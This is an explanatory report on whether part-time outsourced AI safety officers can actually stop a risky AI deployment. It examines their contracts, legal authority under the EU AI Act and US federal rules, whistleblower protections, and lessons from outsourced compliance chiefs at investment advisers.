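# Can part-time outsourced safety executives actually stop a risky AI deployment?

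## What is a part-time outsourced AI safety officer, and what does stopping a deployment take?

A fractional executive is a senior manager who works part-time for a company on a service contract and can serve several companies at once. Firms too small to justify a full-time finance chief or security chief have hired this way for years, and consultants now sell the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. The titles include fractional chief AI officer, outsourced AI officer and fractional chief AI safety officer. In this report, a "contracted safety officer" is anyone in this group who is responsible for AI safety or AI governance at the client company.

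These officers write policies, chair committees and brief boards, but that doesn't mean one of them could stop an AI system from going live when the chief executive wants to launch it. The question can arise at any deployment, which here means putting an AI system into real use, with customers or the company's own staff, or making a major change to one already running.

### Who buys the service, and for how much

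The usual buyer is a mid-sized company in a regulated industry. TrustAI Consulting's *Fractional Chief AI Officer for Regulated Industries* is aimed at healthcare, drug, finance, manufacturing and defence companies with revenue of $50 million to $500 million and five to fifty AI systems. Kriv AI's *Fractional Chief AI Officer (vCAIO)* is aimed at larger clients, with up to $5 billion in revenue, including regional banks and hospital systems. Both firms market the service as cheaper than a full-time hire. TrustAI estimates that a full-time chief AI officer costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more, which is a lot for a company with a dozen AI systems.

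Part-time AI safety officers often work only a few days a month. TrustAI and Alex Goryachev's *Fractional Chief AI Officer* both offer two to four days a month, and Kriv AI offers two, four or eight. Two days a month is about a tenth of a full-time job. Virtova, another provider, describes a much larger commitment of two to three days a week for twelve to eighteen months. It also warns that the title is cosmetic if the officer attends neither the weekly executive meeting nor the quarterly board risk meeting. Virtova has an interest in saying this because it has more days to sell, but the test is reasonable. Kriv AI's cheapest tier would fail it because that tier includes only one executive meeting a month and help preparing for the board. Attendance at board meetings starts at the next tier.

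A fair guess at the price is $8,000 to $25,000 a month for a few days' work, but the data are thin. Kriv AI charges $8,000, $16,000 or $28,000 a month for its three tiers, plus $15,000 to get started. TrustAI charges $15,000 to $25,000. *Fractional Chief AI Officer Cost & Rates*, a benchmark from the marketplace GoFractional, gives a range of $8,400 to $14,000 a month, but it draws on only four job posts and 570 candidate profiles, and it assumes fourteen hours a week because that is typical of fractional executives in general. Negodiuk (2026), in *Top 10 Fractional AI Officer Consultants (2026)*, found that most consultants publish no price, and that published prices range from $2,500 a month to $54,000 a quarter. Negodiuk also sells the service and ranks himself seventh.

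For this money the client mostly gets documents and meetings. Each month TrustAI provides a governance report for the board, an updated register of AI risks, a note on changes in regulation, and the minutes of the AI governance committee, which the officer chairs. Kriv AI adds policy writing, vendor reviews and letters to regulators. It says its officer does not act as a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to put the company's interests first), sign regulatory attestations for the client, or replace the client's independent checking of its models.

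### How common are chief AI officers?

Until recently, few companies had a chief AI officer of any kind. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, published in July 2025, put the share of organizations with one at 26%, up from 11% in 2023. A year later, IBM (2026) reported 76%. Some of that rise may reflect whom IBM asked, since the 2025 figure came from contacting more than 2,300 organizations and the 2026 figure came from a survey of 2,000 chief executives and equivalent senior leaders. IBM didn't separate contractors from employees in either figure.

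Officers in the 2025 survey said companies created the job mainly to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption, and 61% of the officers controlled the AI budget. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) recommends that chief executives give the officer authority over AI priorities, standards and funding gates, "within limits", in order to speed up decisions, expand what works and stop what doesn't. This authority would let the officer stop a project by withholding money, but it is aimed at projects that fail to pay off, so a profitable but dangerous project could pass every funding gate.

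### The Cloud Security Alliance proposal

The role of part-time AI safety officer traces fairly clearly to *The Dawn of the Fractional Chief AI Safety Officer* (Alexander and Reavis, 2025), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security standards for cloud computing and AI. The proposed officer would typically be a former security chief who has learned AI, available for "a few hours a week" or for longer during a project. The officer would watch for risks such as unfairness and systems whose workings nobody can interpret.

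Most of the article is about how the officer helps clients sell to large enterprises. Alexander and Reavis have in mind start-ups and mid-sized AI and cloud vendors. The officer picks the certifications that enterprise customers care about, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The officer also builds an online "Trust Center", where buyers can inspect the company's certificates and test summaries, and helps answer customers' questionnaires. This work helps the vendor satisfy enterprise scrutiny and "shorten sales cycles". The article comes closest to control over a launch when it describes training engineers to "embed safety controls into each release". Alexander and Reavis give the officer no power to approve, pause or stop anything.

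The proposal could still be useful, because a vendor that works through a serious certification probably ends up safer than one that doesn't. But the client it describes hires the officer to remove an obstacle to sales, and an officer who blocks a launch defeats the client's purpose in hiring them.

### What providers offer on stopping

Advertisements are evidence only of what providers offer, not of what happens after the client signs, but they differ a good deal in the authority they describe. *Outsourced AI Officer Services*, from the British firm DPO Centre, covers policies, risk management and "clear accountability" for one to several days a month. It doesn't mention approving, blocking or shutting down a system. Kriv AI's officer has some influence as chair of the committee that governs the client's models, but Kriv AI doesn't say the chair has a veto.

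Other providers come closer to offering an officer who can stop a deployment. In RockCyber's *Fractional Chief AI Officer*, the officer decides who signs off on a model and what evidence a use case needs before it ships, though RockCyber focuses mainly on financial evidence. Virtova's officer decides "who turns it off", and Virtova tells buyers to ask every candidate whether they have ever switched off a live AI system, and why. Its example reasons include a vendor silently changing the model underneath a product. Middlebrook Governance's *A Fractional Head of AI Governance* makes the strongest promise, that an officer working a couple of days a month will review and sign off on a new AI use "before it ships".

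None of the five explains what happens if the client launches without the sign-off. Constellation Research's *The CEO's AI Dashboard, Part 5* advises buyers to give one member of the executive team the power to "review, approve, pause, or stop deployments", which is more power than most of the sellers offer.

### Three grades of power

Suppose a mid-sized lender is about to launch an AI agent, a program that carries out a chain of tasks on its own. The agent will read loan applications, ask applicants for missing papers, approve or decline the smaller loans and pass the rest to staff. The lender contracts a safety officer for two days a month. A week before launch, she notices in the test results that the agent declines seasonal workers far more often than the lender's staff do on the same applications. Nobody can explain why. She wants to delay the launch, but the head of lending wants to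 go ahead.

What happens next depends on which kind of power she holds. If she has a binding veto, the agent cannot lawfully or technically go live without her approval, for example because a law requires her signature or the release software won't run without her key. If she refuses, the agent stays off, even if the chief executive disagrees with her reasons. If she has a power to delay, she can hold the launch until a higher body, such as the board, decides. The board may well overrule her, but the directors have to hear about the seasonal workers first, and the head of lending can't settle the matter alone. If her role is advisory, she has only a right to be heard, and the head of lending can read her memo and still launch the agent on schedule.

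A power to delay is easy to mistake for a veto. If the chief executive has told everyone that no AI launches without the officer's approval, but can withdraw that rule the same afternoon, the officer can at most delay a launch.

There is little survey evidence on who holds which power, and it covers in-house staff. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt even high-priority projects that fail safety standards. Another 42% said a halt would have to involve the board or the chief executive.

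Half is a surprisingly high share. But in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Adobe's head of AI and data governance writes that in most companies the person with authority to stop a model doesn't exist or is a "paper tiger". Governance staff can flag, recommend and escalate, but someone whose main job is shipping products makes the decision. The two accounts may be compatible, since EY asked leaders what authority exists and the Adobe executive describes what people can do with it. The same EY respondents said that 52% of department-level AI projects run without formal approval or oversight, and people with authority to halt a project can't use it if they don't know the project exists. A contractor who comes in twice a month probably has less power to stop a deployment than the in-house leaders in either account, though neither source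 looked at contractors.

### Four conditions for a stop

The lender's officer can stop the launch only if she has the authority to do so, learns about the problem in time, judges it independently, and is protected from reprisal.

Authority means a veto or at least a power to delay. A safety officer needs it when the company still wants to launch after hearing her objections. Without it, she can sometimes stop a launch by persuading people, such as the head of lending, to change their minds, and for many companies that may be the most useful thing she does.

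The officer has to learn about a risk before the launch, in a form she can act on. In the example, she happened to look at the right test results a week before the launch. If her two days had fallen at the start of the month, before the tests ran, she would have had a veto but known of no reason to use it. Outsourced compliance chiefs at investment firms, who also work for several clients at once, face the same difficulty.

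The officer can lose her independence of judgement even if nobody pressures her. She likes the client and helped design the approval process, and the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is. If she wants the launch to succeed, she may decide that the seasonal workers are a quirk of a small sample. A success fee, due only if the launch goes ahead, would make that more likely.

Protection from reprisal matters because a company that can't revoke an officer's veto can still dismiss the officer. If the lender ends her contract, her veto passes to a successor the lender chooses. Contracts in this trade are easy to end. Alex Goryachev's engagements run month to month after the first three months, with 30 days' notice, but Kriv AI requires a twelve-month minimum and 90 days' notice after that. If the board gets an AI update only once a quarter, as on TrustAI's schedule, a 30-day notice period can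 run out before the directors next hear from the officer.

A stop needs all four conditions, so it can be unlikely even when each condition is likely. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only 41% of the time. The 80% figure is made up, and the conditions surely aren't independent, since an officer who answers to the board is likely to be both better informed and harder to dismiss. Even so, strengthening the officer's formal authority does little if she learns of the launch only when it is publicly announced.

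### Gatekeepers

An outsider who holds no office in a company can still stop it by refusing to cooperate. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold private parties with this power liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. In the standard case, an accountant who gives no orders refuses to sign false accounts, and the company needs that signature.

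The best-known explanation for why an accountant would refuse a paying client is reputation. The law professor John Coffee made this argument in a book also called *Gatekeepers* (2006). *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox, 2008) summarizes it: a gatekeeper is a "reputational intermediary" who deals with the market repeatedly and builds credibility by vouching only for statements that he or she reasonably believes. Each new signature puts that credibility at risk. One client's fee is worth less than the trust of all the other clients, so an honest refusal is also the profitable choice. Coffee wrote the book because this mechanism had just failed on a large scale. Managers hire and fire most gatekeepers, and the gatekeepers had become compliant instead of keeping watch.

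A contracted safety officer with several clients resembles a gatekeeper in some ways, because she has a reputation to protect and outsiders can't easily check AI safety for themselves. But her reputation gives her a reason to be careful only if someone outside the company relies on her word and later finds out whether it was good. The lender's applicants will never hear of her. In the Alexander and Reavis proposal, customers rely on certificates that she helps the company obtain but doesn't issue. If the bank that finances the lender refused to fund the agent's loans without her signature, she could stop the launch even without a veto. None of the providers above offers such a signature, and Kriv AI expressly declines to sign the regulatory attestations that would come closest to one.

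## Does the law or the contract give the officer power to say no?

Several laws can force an organization to take an AI system offline, but nearly all of them place that duty on the organization and let it decide which of its people may say no. A contracted safety officer gets most of her formal power from her contract, which usually gives her very little. One easy way for her to apply pressure is to send a written objection to people who could be personally liable for ignoring it.

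### A contractor can hold the post

US financial regulators already let outsiders hold senior security posts. New York's Department of Financial Services requires the firms it licenses, such as insurers and money transmitters, to name a chief information security officer. *Cybersecurity governance*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, allows that officer to work for an outside service provider. The firm must then remain responsible for compliance, name a senior member of its own staff to direct and oversee the provider, and require the provider to maintain a cybersecurity program that protects the firm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sets the same conditions in *16 CFR 314.4*, part of its Safeguards Rule, for outsourcing the "Qualified Individual" who runs information security at non-bank lenders and similar businesses.

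Under both rules, a company remains responsible even if it hires a contractor. If a badly secured AI agent exposed loan applications at the lender in the earlier example, the FTC could still pursue the lender, so the lender has a reason to take a contractor's warning seriously. But both rules put the contractor under a senior employee, and none of their conditions stops the lender from choosing one who wants the launch to go ahead.

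The rules do give the contractor some standing. The FTC rule (eCFR, *§ 314.4 Elements*) makes the Qualified Individual responsible for "enforcing" the security program as well as implementing it. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations require the security chief to report in writing to the firm's senior governing body at least once a year. According to ComplianceForge, a vendor of compliance documents, the security chief and the highest-ranking executive must also sign an annual filing. An outsider who refused to sign would cause the client real trouble, so this comes close to the power to withhold approval. However, the filing is a yearly statement about the firm's compliance, and no particular launch depends on it.

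Both rules are about information security. They would help the lender's officer if the agent mishandled applicants' data, but not if it unfairly declined seasonal workers. Neither rule requires a company to appoint an AI safety officer.

### The EU AI Act puts the duty on the company

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, goes further. It sets duties for "deployers", the organizations that use an AI system. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender's agent would probably count as high-risk if the lender operated in the EU.

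The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights to suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The officer's note about seasonal workers could supply that reason, and a chief executive who ignored it might put the company in breach of the law. But the company decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it doesn't need the officer's agreement to carry on. A regulator may disagree, though probably only after the agent has been declining people for months.

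Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". A contractor could be one of them, since the article doesn't require an employee. The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the overseer can override an output or halt the system. But this power applies only to a system that is already running, and most companies will presumably give it to the staff who watch the system every day. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources, so a lender could comply without giving its part-time safety officer any authority. The officer also has no power comparable to that of the "qualified person" who must certify each batch of medicine before it is sold in the EU.

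These duties don't bind deployers yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* describes the delay as covering the whole part of the Act that contains Article 26. The preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national governments. The amendments did not change the requirement about overseers' authority, according to the updated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

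The Act prohibits some uses of AI altogether, and the 2026 amendments add the generation of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. If a client plans a banned use, the officer only has to show that the ban applies, so she doesn't need a veto. Most deployments that would worry a safety officer are legal, though, and the bans almost certainly don't cover the seasonal workers' case.

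### US federal agencies have something closer to a veto

The closest thing to a legal stop involving an AI officer applies only inside the US government. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), from White House budget director Russell Vought, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact, and someone who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. If a high-impact use falls short of these minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

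Every agency has a chief AI officer, and only that officer can waive one of the practices. The officer must first find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must then report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time and can overrule a colleague's decision that a use isn't high-impact. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices only if the officer certifies them.

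This gives the officer a veto over systems that fail the tests, because the agency has to switch them off unless they get a waiver. The veto doesn't cover systems that pass. A different official can sign to accept the remaining risk, and Vought encourages agencies to pick someone accountable for the system's intended results. A federal lending agent could complete every assessment and go live despite the chief AI officer's recorded doubts.

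The officer also has reasons to grant waivers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who can refuse a waiver is also responsible for spreading AI through the agency. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis of the memorandum, finds that the grounds for a waiver are broader than in the Biden administration's version. Langevin also found that some officers hold the post alongside unrelated duties and have little support, which seems similar to a contracted officer's position. An outside contractor would struggle to qualify for the federal job, however, because Vought ties it to senior civil service grades or their equivalents.

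Homeland Security has widened the waiver power further. Its AI directive, in force since September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Bowman has a point, because an officer who alone can lift a ban becomes the obvious person to pressure when the agency wants the banned system.

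Agencies have switched off some systems under M-25-21, which gave them until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the standards. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and kept 90 running. The General Services Administration said it hadn't needed to terminate anything.

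Other agencies decided that some of their systems were no longer high-impact, which freed those systems from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with its AI records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. Energy also had one of the few waivers then in use, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

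These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, and FedScoop named no chief AI officer who had refused a waiver that a program manager wanted. Agencies clearly can take systems out of service under the memorandum, but it's unclear from this evidence whether an officer can make that happen against determined opposition. The bigger weakness is probably that uses can be relabelled as not high-impact. Vought listed pre-employment screening among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. But *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants likely falls outside that category.

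M-25-21 doesn't bind private companies, but a company could copy its design into a contract. The lender could agree that any agent that fails a listed test stays off unless the safety officer signs a waiver. Launching that agent would then require her signature, which puts her in a stronger position than if she had to intervene to stop it. But if the chief executive could cancel the arrangement, the officer could still only delay the launch.

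### Whistleblower laws often leave contractors out

Laws against retaliation could give an officer some of the protection she needs, but California's SB 53, the best-known American AI law, offers a contractor almost none. Passed in 2025, it bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to a manager who can act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts of SB 53 included contractors but the final amendment removed them.

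LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. An officer who gives each of several clients two days a month could hardly make that argument. Even for employees, SB 53 covers only reports of a breach of the law or of a danger involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

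In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court took a broader view of a different law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed to combat corporate fraud after the energy company Enron collapsed. Two employees of private firms that ran the Fidelity mutual funds said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns. The funds were publicly regulated but had no employees of their own. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the act protects employees of a public company's private contractors.

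*Lawson* could help a safety officer employed by a consultancy. If the consultancy fired her for reporting that a publicly traded client was deceiving investors about its AI, she might have a claim against the consultancy. The ruling helps a freelancer much less, because she isn't anyone's employee. The case also didn't involve a client dropping a contractor, the reprisal an outsourced officer has most reason to fear. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules, so a warning that an AI agent is unsafe or unfair wouldn't normally qualify.

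The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Senate, would fill part of this gap. It would cover current and former independent contractors as well as employees, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. AIWI, which supports the bill, notes that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, so the whistleblower wouldn't need to prove a breach of the law. Senator Chuck Grassley, the sponsor, announced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in favor of it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

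Contractors have more protection in some other places. LawAI points out that New York's whistleblower law protects them and covers dangers to public health and safety. The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed people and counts early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. These laws can discourage a client from dismissing an officer who objects. But they mostly offer a remedy afterwards, and the AI system may have been running for a year or more by the time the officer wins her case.

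### What prosecutors ask about outsourced compliance

The US Justice Department gives companies another reason to listen. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, apparently last revised in September 2024, lists questions for prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. If the company has outsourced any compliance work, prosecutors ask why, who oversees the outside firm, how much company information the firm can see, and how the company has checked that the arrangement works. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped, changed, or further examined a deal because compliance staff raised concerns.

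Companies whose officers sometimes win do better on the last question. A lender that could show it had delayed two launches on its officer's advice would look better to a prosecutor than one whose officer had approved everything. But the guidance doesn't require anyone to stop a project, and it matters only once the department is investigating a possible crime. A company could also halt a minor project just to have it on record, then launch the profitable one.

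### What the contract usually provides

Consultancy contracts usually describe the service as advice and leave all decisions to the client. The client keeps control of its business, and the consultant avoids responsibility for choices she didn't make. Under these terms, a title like "chief AI safety officer" gives her no power beyond the right to be heard. If the provider's brochure promises that she will sign off on every launch, the client should check whether the contract makes her signature a condition of launching.

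Most of these contracts also let the client leave without giving a reason, often on 30 days' notice, so a client can drop an objecting officer well before a planned launch. The officer could ask for a clause that requires the board to hear her reasons before her contract ends, or one that keeps her objection in force until her successor has reviewed it in writing. Neither clause would burden the client much, but a consultant with competitors may not want to ask for one.

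Consultants typically cap their liability, often at the fees for the previous twelve months. At TrustAI's prices, that would be $180,000 to $300,000. The cap lets one person afford to take the job, but it also means that she risks far less than the public does when she approves a bad system. Without a cap, she might turn down the job or refuse almost every launch.

A typical confidentiality clause would bar the officer from warning the lender's applicants, its bank or the press about the problem. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US law from 2016, gives individuals, including contractors and consultants, immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity doesn't stop the client from ending her contract, and it doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law.

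### How a written objection can work without a veto

If the lender's officer has the standard contract and can only advise, she can still put her findings about the seasonal workers in a memo. She can add that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a declined applicant to specific reasons, which the lender may be unable to give. She can send the memo to the head of lending and ask for a copy to go to the board, so that nobody who receives it can later claim not to have known.

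Knowledge matters because of a line of cases in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that directors can be personally liable if they fail to oversee the company in good faith. Later rulings defined that failure as either making no real effort to set up a reporting system or consciously ignoring warning signs. In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that corporate officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. The head of lending, and not only the board, could therefore risk personal liability by ignoring the memo.

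If a court treated the safety officer as a corporate officer, she too would have a duty under the McDonald's ruling to report serious warning signs to her superiors. Whether a part-time contractor with "chief" in her title counts as a corporate officer probably depends on her contract and what she does. Kriv AI's statement that its officer isn't a fiduciary looks like an attempt to avoid that duty.

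The pressure has limits, because a *Caremark* suit is about harm to the company, and shareholders usually bring it on the company's behalf after the damage is done. The applicants whom the agent turned down can't bring one. Many of the mid-sized companies that hire contracted officers are privately owned, and if the owner is pushing for the launch, there may be no other shareholder to sue. Courts are much more willing to hold directors liable for ignoring signs of lawbreaking than for taking a bad business risk, so a memo that identifies a legal problem puts more pressure on them than one that calls the agent unsafe.

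Directors can also protect themselves without following the officer's advice. In March 2023 the Delaware court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings, even though the response hadn't fixed everything. The lender's board could read the memo, question the head of lending, accept a fairly weak explanation and record the discussion in its minutes. The directors would then probably avoid liability, and the agent could go live on schedule.

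## Can someone present a few hours a week learn of the danger in time?

An officer can object in writing only to a problem she has found. The lender's officer found the problem with seasonal workers partly by luck. If she had missed it, neither her contract nor the directors' fear of liability would have made any difference.

Nobody seems to have measured how often contracted AI safety officers learn of a danger in time. But US investment firms have hired part-time outsiders as compliance chiefs for years, and some medical laboratories have part-time directors. Evidence from both fields suggests that a part-timer can learn of a danger in time, but probably not if the people who want to go ahead choose what she sees. The number of hours she works also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect.

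### What examiners found at investment advisers

Investment advisers are firms that manage or advise on other people's money for a fee. Those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must name a chief compliance officer, who runs the firm's policies for obeying securities law. The SEC wrote in 2003 that this officer should have enough seniority and authority "to compel others to adhere" to the policies, according to Venable's *SEC Focus on CCO Outsourcing* (2016). Some firms outsource the job to a consultant or law firm.

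In 2015 the SEC's examiners carried out nearly 20 examinations of advisers and investment funds with outsourced chief compliance officers. They published their findings that November as a "risk alert", a warning to the industry. Morgan Lewis' *SEC exam staff shares observations on outsourced chief compliance officers* reports that the examiners interviewed both the chiefs and senior employees. They assessed whether the chief had enough authority and resources, and whether the firm's compliance program could catch violations early or only reacted to them.

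ThinkAdvisor's *Outsourcing Compliance Officer Role Can Be Rife With Risk* (2015) reports that some outsourced compliance chiefs couldn't describe the risks of the business they were responsible for, and that in some cases the firm's own managers described different risks from the ones the chief did. This is worrying for anyone who wants a part-timer to stop a risky deployment, because a chief with the wrong list of risks will look in the wrong places however many hours she works.

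Standard paperwork was part of the cause. Some chiefs gathered information with generic checklists that didn't fit the client's business, and some wrote compliance manuals from templates, leaving in policies for things the client didn't do. Morgan Lewis adds that some chiefs knew too little about the client to notice when answers on a questionnaire didn't make sense. A contracted AI safety officer who sends every client the same risk questionnaire would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because a lending agent and a hospital's triage tool have less in common than two investment advisers do.

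The examiners also found that some firms could choose which records to show the chief for the annual review of the compliance program. Chiefs who could get records themselves wrote reviews that "more accurately reflected" what the firm did, according to Mondaq's *SEC Concern Over Outsourcing Compliance Functions* (2015). Even when a client isn't trying to hide anything, a busy employee who is asked for sample files will tend to pick tidy ones.

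Some chiefs rarely visited, and read only a few documents when they did. The examiners thought this reduced the chiefs' authority as well as their knowledge, because people in the firm hardly knew them. Chiefs who dealt with staff often and in person understood the business better, and ThinkAdvisor reports that they could typically get the changes they thought necessary. So two of the four conditions for a stop, authority and knowledge in time, seem to depend partly on frequent, in-person contact with staff.

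Finally, some providers didn't have the resources to serve all their clients, especially when the clients were in different businesses and far apart. Goodwin's *SEC Releases Risk Alert Related to Outsourcing of Chief Compliance Officer Duties* (2015) lists serving fewer firms among the signs of an effective compliance chief, along with frequent in-person contact, on-demand access to records and checklists written for each client.

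### No comparison group

The examiners couldn't show that outsourcing made compliance worse, because every firm in the initiative had an outsourced chief and there was no matching group of firms with in-house chiefs. In-house chiefs use templates too. Robert Grohowski, then general counsel of the Investment Adviser Association, told ThinkAdvisor that the alert held lessons for in-house chiefs as well, and Morgan Lewis thought the issues applied to any compliance program. The sample was also small, with twenty examinations when there were about 11,000 registered advisers.

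The alert does allow a comparison within the group between arrangements that worked and those that didn't, though it's unclear what caused the difference. A firm that takes compliance seriously will probably invite its chief in more often, hand over records more readily and break fewer rules, and it might have broken few rules even if the chief had never visited. Still, frequent visits, ready access to records and fewer broken rules occurred together, which is useful to a client that has already decided to hire a part-timer and mostly needs to know which kind of arrangement to choose.

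Compliance chiefs also have two advantages that AI safety officers mostly lack. Securities law gives them a long rulebook to check the client against, and SEC examiners may visit and ask about their work. If some chiefs still couldn't name the client's main risks, an AI safety officer without these advantages will probably find it harder to identify them.

### How many clients can one person serve?

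Outsourcing has grown since the alert. Financial Planning's *More RIAs are outsourcing their compliance. Is that a problem?* reports that third parties paid nearly 8% of compliance chiefs at SEC-registered advisers in 2024, and that the share had risen for three years in a row. Across the industry, more than 2,500 chiefs covered at least two advisers at once, though this count may include in-house chiefs who also cover a sister company. Most outsourced chiefs served two or three firms. More than 60 people served five or more, and just over a dozen served ten or more.

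No rule limits how many firms an outsourced compliance chief can serve. Stacy Sizemore, who does this job at the consulting firm tru Independence, told Financial Planning that she was serving 14 firms. That was more than usual because she was filling in at some firms just joining the service. She thought six to eight was about right. Confluence, another compliance consultancy, doesn't let anyone serve as chief for more than three. Its director of institutional engagement, Victoria Olson DeLucia, said a person can't keep up a continual dialogue with many firms because "there's only so many hours in the day".

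The arithmetic is simple if a full-time month has 160 working hours and the chief divides them equally.

| Clients | Hours per client per month | Who works this way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | Confluence's upper limit |
| 6 | 27 | Low end of Sizemore's preferred range |
| 8 | 20 | High end of Sizemore's preferred range |
| 10 | 16 | Anyone selling two days a month to each client |
| 14 | 11 | Sizemore at the time of the interview |

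These figures overstate the time a chief has, because they leave out travel, training and finding new clients. But she may have a team to help her, and small advisers tend to do much the same thing from month to month, so eleven hours may cover more than it seems.

The row for ten clients is the relevant one for AI, because several AI providers offer commitments as low as two days a month, and a consultant who filled her month with such clients would have ten. Only about a dozen compliance chiefs in the whole industry have that many. An AI consultant may have fewer, but a client cannot know unless it asks. DeLucia advises firms to ask how many other clients a prospective chief has and what the maximum could be, which seems like good advice for anyone buying AI oversight too.

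Paperwork also takes up some of the hours. Suppose the monthly reports and committee minutes that TrustAI promises take ten of the sixteen hours (a guess). The remaining six give a client with a dozen AI systems half an hour per system per month. That might be enough to read a summary somebody else wrote, but it isn't enough to go through test results and notice a problem with the results for seasonal workers.

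### The Osunkwo case

David Osunkwo, an outsourced compliance chief, got into trouble for relying on a number from his client. Strategic Consulting Advisors, where he was a principal, supplied him to two affiliated investment advisers, Aegis Capital and Circle One. Part of his job was to prepare and file Form ADV, the public form on which an adviser tells the SEC how much money it manages.

In spring 2011 Osunkwo needed the figures for the end of 2010. The client's chief investment officer emailed him estimates, which the SEC's *In the Matter of David I. Osunkwo* (2017) quotes. The officer began with "I believe", put one component at "probably higher than $50m", and said he hoped another employee had already given Osunkwo a number. The total came to about $182 million, which Osunkwo filed on 4 April along with a count of 1,289 client accounts. With the deadline close, he also stated on the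 form that the chief investment officer had certified it, without checking with him first.

The firms managed about $63 million, so the form overstated the total by $119 million, and it overstated the number of accounts by at least 1,000. The SEC found that Osunkwo hadn't done enough to check the estimates. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $30,000, and accepted a twelve-month suspension from the industry. In November 2017 the SEC also temporarily suspended him from practising before it as a lawyer (SEC's *In the Matter of David I. Osunkwo, Esq* (2017)).

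Before the settlement, Osunkwo argued in *Respondent David I. Osunkwo's Pre-Hearing Brief* that a compliance chief may rely on senior managers, that the figures had raised no red flags, and that the SEC's 2009 examination hadn't criticized how Aegis counted its assets. He also argued that he would have got the same number if he had bypassed the investment chief and asked the operations staff.

The last argument may well be true, but his own account weakens it. SEC examiners arrived that August and asked for the details behind the figures. Osunkwo then learned that the client had counted accounts it didn't manage, including some where its staff only earned brokerage commissions. He asked for hard copies of all the investment management agreements, as he presumably could have done in March, then reviewed them and confirmed that the client had misunderstood the rules for counting.

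At most 289 of the 1,289 accounts belonged in the count, so if Osunkwo had picked five at random and asked to see the agreement behind each, the chance that all five belonged was less than one in a thousand. Someone with eleven hours a month can check five accounts, so the problem wasn't really a shortage of hours. He asked for the total from the person who had it, when he needed to choose a few of the underlying records himself.

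An AI safety officer can also check samples, but some dangers are harder to catch that way. She could not have found the problem with seasonal workers from any single declined loan application, because each refusal could look reasonable. She would need hundreds of decisions sorted by type of work, and someone would have to produce that data for her.

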